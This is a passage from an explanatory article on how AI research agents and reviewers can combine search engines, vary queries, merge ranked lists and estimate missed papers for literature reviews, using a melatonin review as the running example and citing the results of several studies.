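| Median length of the search results per question, in tokens | 7,810 | 5,911 | 2,704 |

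The wording of the queries doesn't explain Brave's lead in evidence. For 74 questions, the agent's first query was identical with all three APIs, and those queries returned supporting evidence for 20 of the questions on Brave, 10 on Tavily and 7 on Firecrawl. Brave's snippets were much longer, though, so its lead may come from the amount of text rather than better ranking.

The APIs also led to correct answers on different questions. The agent answered 10 questions correctly with all three APIs, 12 with exactly two and 22 with only one. At least one API led to a correct answer on 44 questions, compared with 26 for the best API alone.

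The 44 is an upper limit, because Selvam and Ghosh used the answer key to pick the right answer among the three APIs' answers. Without the key, someone with three different answers would have to guess. Accepting only answers that two APIs agreed on would get 22 questions right, fewer than Firecrawl alone. Some of the gain may also be chance, because the researchers ran each API only once. In coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, repeated runs with identical settings together solved more problems than a single run did.

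A literature review can come closer to the ceiling, because the reviewer can keep the melatonin trials from all three APIs and judge each one by reading it, instead of choosing between lists of sources.

### Wording the queries differently

Query diversification means searching for the same thing in different ways. Someone reviewing the evidence on melatonin could try synonyms ("sleep onset latency" and "time to fall asleep"), opposing phrasings ("melatonin improves sleep" and "melatonin no better than placebo"), and other languages. They could also search separately for counter-evidence, such as side effects or trials that found no benefit.

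By default, agents vary their queries very little. Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, ran small open models four times on each question and found that the runs often began with nearly the same query, read the same pages and failed together. For one question, the model had to find the number of the NASA award that supported a particular author's work. All four runs put every name from the question into one query, found the same wrong number in another paper, and ran out of searches.

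Their remedy, DivInit, changes only the first query:

1. The model writes 16 candidate queries at once.
2. A program picks the two that have the fewest words in common.
3. It adds the candidate least like those already picked, and then one more, to make four.
4. Each of the four queries starts its own run.

The share of multi-step questions that at least one run answered correctly typically rose by five to seven percentage points. With Qwen3-8B, it rose from 38.6% to 46.0%. Raising the temperature helped less, and in a test on Qwen3-8B, also diversifying the later queries added nothing. This fits the finding by Zhai and colleagues that early differences between runs matter most. But a score that counts any correct run is also an upper limit, for the same reason as the 44.

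Rewording a query brings in fewer new pages each time. *ITER* (2026) examines 26,482 recorded runs of an agent that received ten results per search. All ten were new in the first search, but on average 7.6 were new in the second, 6.6 in the third and 3.9 from the eighth onward. New queries also need to cover different points. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 41.6% for a system that sends several distinct queries at once and 39.7% for a version that only rephrases. It also notes that too many queries add repetition.

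Generated queries can do worse than the original question. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) had six language models write sets of queries for the questions in BrowseComp-Plus. For every model, searching with the original question found more of the documents that contained the answer, by 7 to 13 points. The generated queries did better on only 8% to 12% of questions. These questions are long and full of clues, so a shorter query may drop the combination that identifies the right page. This is less of a problem for a short question, such as one about melatonin, because it has fewer clues to drop.

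In the same study, an agent that used earlier results to write each new query found 50.4% of the documents with the answer. Searching only the original question found 37.1% when it returned the same number of pages. It therefore makes sense to search the original question first and then add variants.

People may still choose synonyms for database searches at least as well as language models do. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) compares queries for one sample topic, and the manual query, which combined subject headings with varied synonyms, did best. Some of the generated queries required documents to mention "systematic review", which often excluded every relevant document. The models in that test are now old, so current ones may do better.

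Agents have difficulty searching in other languages. For *CocoonBench*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that require names from at least two languages. One depends on a church whose name appears in their data only in French and a man whose name appears only in Serbian. Ten models answered between 34% and 70% correctly. The agent stayed in the language of the question or got stuck in English in only 5.8% of the errors that the researchers could classify. More often it switched to a language that didn't help (22.2%) or stopped after searching in only some of the necessary languages (37.8%).

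A reviewer should therefore name the languages to search instead of telling the agent to search widely. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) reports that agents answering English questions find less of the evidence when it is in other languages and cite it less reliably, so a reviewer should check foreign-language trials with particular care. Naming the languages may help a melatonin review less than these tests suggest, because many trials published in other languages have an English abstract.

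Instructions to look for counter-evidence had mixed results in Xiao and Yu's tests. Agents also may not read what a successful query finds. When Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the search results, agents often didn't open it.

These tests measured accuracy or the share of documents found, and none measured whether the evidence became more balanced. Opposing phrasings could even skew it. If 30 melatonin trials found a benefit and 10 did not, a reviewer who takes the top ten results for "melatonin improves sleep" and the top ten for "melatonin no better than placebo" might get ten trials of each kind, and a literature that is 75% favorable would look evenly split. Opposing queries help find studies, but the mix they return doesn't measure the balance of the literature.

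### Merging the result lists

Several searches produce several ranked lists, and the reviewer has to decide what to read first. The engines' own relevance scores are little help because each engine uses its own scale. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this by using only each document's position:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d in each list)

The sum covers all the lists, and a list that doesn't contain the document adds zero. The constant k controls how much the top ranks count. *MTRACE* (2025) and *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) both set it to 60.

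Suppose Brave ranks trial A first and Tavily doesn't return it, while both engines rank trial B fifth. Trial A scores 1/61, or 0.016. Trial B scores 1/65 + 1/65, or 0.031, so it ranks above trial A.

When two lists have ten results each and k is 60, any document in both lists outranks any document in only one. A document that is last in both scores 2/70, or 0.029, while a document that is first in only one scores 1/61, or 0.016. Only a k below 8 would reverse that order. A reviewer who merges two lists this way and reads the top few results will mainly read documents that both engines found. The trials that only the second engine found, which are the reason for using it, will rank below them.

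A test at Dell shows how merging search results can lose documents. For *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026) wrote 115 support questions, each based on a known help article. They searched with each question and with a language model's rewording of it, then merged the lists with reciprocal rank fusion and kept ten results. Rewording brought in new material: under two of the three rewording instructions, the two searches shared only about one of their top ten results. But the right article appeared in the merged ten for 44% to 48% of questions, compared with 50% to 51% for the original question alone. They found that many of the new passages repeated others and pushed useful ones out.

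That drop is only four to seven questions. The merged lists also did slightly better in the top three, though not significantly. Still, the test gives no reason to expect that merging result lists and cutting them short will improve a search. A reviewer can use reciprocal rank fusion to order the results, and then read the whole list.

### Estimating how many papers every search missed

The overlap between two searches can also indicate how many papers neither of them found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the researchers infer that they marked about a third of the population.

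Suppose engine A finds 40 relevant papers on melatonin, engine B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. Engine A found 20 of engine B's 30 papers, or two-thirds. If engine A also found two-thirds of all the relevant papers, its 40 papers are two-thirds of the total, which must be 60. In general,

estimated total = (papers from A × papers from B) / papers in both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The two engines found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different papers between them, so about 10 remain unfound.

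Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, applied this technique to trials in one diabetes journal. They compared a Medline search with a hand search of the journal and estimated a total of 160 trials, including two that both searches had missed. For small numbers they recommend a corrected formula, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. For the melatonin example it gives 59.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 to 70, so the number of unfound papers could be anything from none to 20.

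The formula assumes that finding a paper with one engine makes it no more likely that the other will find it. This assumption fails when the engines have similar indexes. Suppose 100 relevant papers exist, but both engines search an index that contains only 60 of them. Engine A finds 40 of the 60, engine B finds 30, and by chance 20 are the same. The counts match the earlier example, so the estimate is again 60. This is the correct number for the index and implies that 10 papers remain unfound, but 50 of the 100 relevant papers do.

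Similar ranking has the same effect. Suppose 60 papers exist and the index contains them all, but both engines rank much-cited papers higher, so their results share 25 papers instead of 20. The estimate falls to 48. Together the engines have found 45 papers, so only three seem to be missing, when 15 actually are.

Something similar happened in a test reported in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). Two AI reviewers looked for 150 known errors and found 56 and 64, with 35 in common. The formula would put the total at about 102, which would mean the reviewers had missed 17 errors, but they had missed 65. The test involved reviewing, not searching, but two search engines that easily find the same papers would lead to the same kind of underestimate.

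The estimate can also be too high. If five of the 20 shared melatonin papers have different web addresses in the two lists and the reviewer doesn't notice, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 80. Two engines that specialize in different kinds of paper will also have little overlap, which inflates the estimate. The formula requires all the relevant papers that each search could find. It doesn't work on two short lists of top results, because a low overlap may then show only that the engines rank the same papers differently.

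Some statistical models allow for dependence between sources, but their estimates can differ a lot. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two medical reviews for which two models gave different estimates of the number of missing articles: 82 and 127 for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other.

Reviewers should also do the calculation themselves. In a task described in *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent was told to use capture-recapture to estimate how many different documents several sources held. It named the method but assumed a size for each source instead of applying it, and its total was about a tenth of the true figure of 1,505.

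A simpler check is whether the search found papers the reviewer already knows are relevant. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) checked its search against the reference lists of two earlier surveys and reported that it had found 95% of the relevant papers on them. This check has the same weakness, because earlier surveys tend to list the papers that are easy to find.

### Keeping everything or only what the searches share

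After several searches, a reviewer can keep every relevant paper that any search found (the union) or only those that every search found (the intersection). The intersection is the steadier choice and the union the broader one only if some papers are much easier to find than others, though people often treat them this way.

Suppose there are 50 relevant trials. Each search has a 95% chance of finding each of 10 prominent trials and a 20% chance of finding each of the other 40. The table shows what a reviewer would find with three independent searches, and how much that list would overlap with the list from three new searches.

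| Rule | Trials kept, on average | Jaccard overlap with a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 18 | 0.44 |
| Found by all three searches | 9 | 0.70 |
| Found by at least two | 14 | 0.58 |
| Found by any | 30 | 0.49 |

The intersection is the steadiest because it consists almost entirely of the prominent trials. The union covers more than three times as many trials and is still a little steadier than a single search.

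If all 50 trials were instead equally hard to find, each with a 35% chance of appearing in a search, a single search would again find about 18. The intersection of three searches would contain only about two, and two such intersections would overlap by only 0.02. The union of three searches would contain about 36 trials, and two such unions would overlap by 0.57, so the union would be both broader and more consistent. A reviewer should therefore check that there is a stable core of results that keep appearing before choosing the intersection. Google's AI Overviews seem to have one, since Mehri and colleagues found that pages cited on several days usually kept appearing.

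A systematic review should use the union of the search results and screen every paper against its criteria, because missing a trial can change the conclusion, while screening an irrelevant one only takes time. Questions about harm also call for the union, since a rare side effect may appear in only one report. The intersection suits a short briefing or a monthly summary that should change only when the main evidence does. Zhai and colleagues took the intersection of queries, running only those that appeared in every proposed set.

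A reviewer can get much of the benefit of both broad coverage and consistent results by keeping every paper that any search found and recording how many searches found each one. Readers who need only the papers that turned up consistently can then filter for them.

### Shared indexes and shared biases

Agreement between engines proves little if they use the same index or share a bias. In their test, Selvam and Ghosh asked how many times the singer Blake Shelton had won *The Voice* as a coach between 2015 and 2023. The agent answered nine with all three APIs. The correct answer is five. Nine is his total for all his seasons on the show, and many snippets repeated it. Checking a second and a third engine would have made the wrong answer look more certain. Research agents may be especially prone to this error because, according to *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), they tend to use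 information that many passages repeat and ignore information that few mention.

Keeping only the studies that several searches all find can make a shared bias much worse. In the earlier example of an evenly split pool, a search finds 40% of the supporting studies and 20% of the opposing ones, so two-thirds of the studies it finds support the claim. Of the studies that three such searches all find, 89% support it, because 0.4³ is eight times 0.2³. Of the studies that at least one of the three finds, 62% support it, which is closer to the true 50%.

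The objection is therefore a strong argument against treating agreement as proof and against keeping only the papers both engines find. It is a weaker argument against cross-engine checks in general, because a relevant paper that only the second engine finds is a real gain, however similar the two engines are. Shared blind spots make the estimate of missing papers too low, so a high estimate is still a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is not a good reason to stop.

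To find papers that several engines all miss, a reviewer needs a different kind of search method, not just another engine. Ewald et al. (2022), in *Searching two or more databases decreased the risk of missing relevant studies*, looked at 265 references that databases contained but searches had failed to find. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references that the searches found, and the missed references were more often old. Another keyword search would probably miss many of the same papers.

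Citation searching, which follows the references of known papers and looks for later papers that cite them, depends much less on the words in a title or abstract than keyword searching does. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software testing, found 54 studies through database searches and 29 more through citation searching. But researchers tend to cite positive trials more often, which biases citation searching toward those trials, so a search of trial registries is a useful addition.

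### What the extra searching costs

Additional searches bring in fewer relevant papers per record retrieved. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* gives figures for medical databases, based on 1,746 references included in systematic reviews.

| Databases | Records found | Share of relevant references found | Reviews with nothing missed | Records read per relevant reference |
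|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE | 56,340 | 78.8% | 8.6% | 41 |
| Embase | 85,521 | 85.9% | 13.8% | 57 |
| Embase and MEDLINE | 100,444 | 92.8% | 24.1% | 62 |
| Embase and Web of Science | 104,444 | 90.8% | 27.6% | 66 |

Adding MEDLINE to Embase brought in 14,923 more records and 121 more relevant references, so reviewers had to screen about 123 records for each reference gained, about twice as many as with Embase alone. That average doesn't show how much a single review can miss. Even with Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar together, a review had a 33% chance of missing more than 5% of its references.

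The extra references are worth the work only if they would change the conclusion. Ewald et al. found that limited searches had retrieved 52% to 79% of the references in reviews where they would have reversed the conclusion, and 20% to 54% in reviews where they would have left no conclusion at all. Adding a second database therefore probably matters more than adding later ones, unless the missing studies are mostly unfavorable.

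For an agent, each extra engine uses about as many tokens as another run. Selvam and Ghosh's agent used between 54,000 and 60,000 tokens per question with each API, so using all three would take about 172,000. Dell's second query added less overhead, raising the average retrieval time from 55 to 66 seconds. Longer result lists add even less, but they may not help the agent. Pagadala and colleagues tested agents that had received a wrong hint. Increasing the results per search from five to 20 raised the share of documents with the answer that the agents found by 8.6 points, but hardly changed their accuracy.

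A reviewer can limit unproductive searches by counting how many new relevant studies each search adds and changing the method when several in a row add none. For example, if three rewordings of a melatonin query on one engine find no new trials, trying another engine or following citations is more likely to find one than a fourth rewording.
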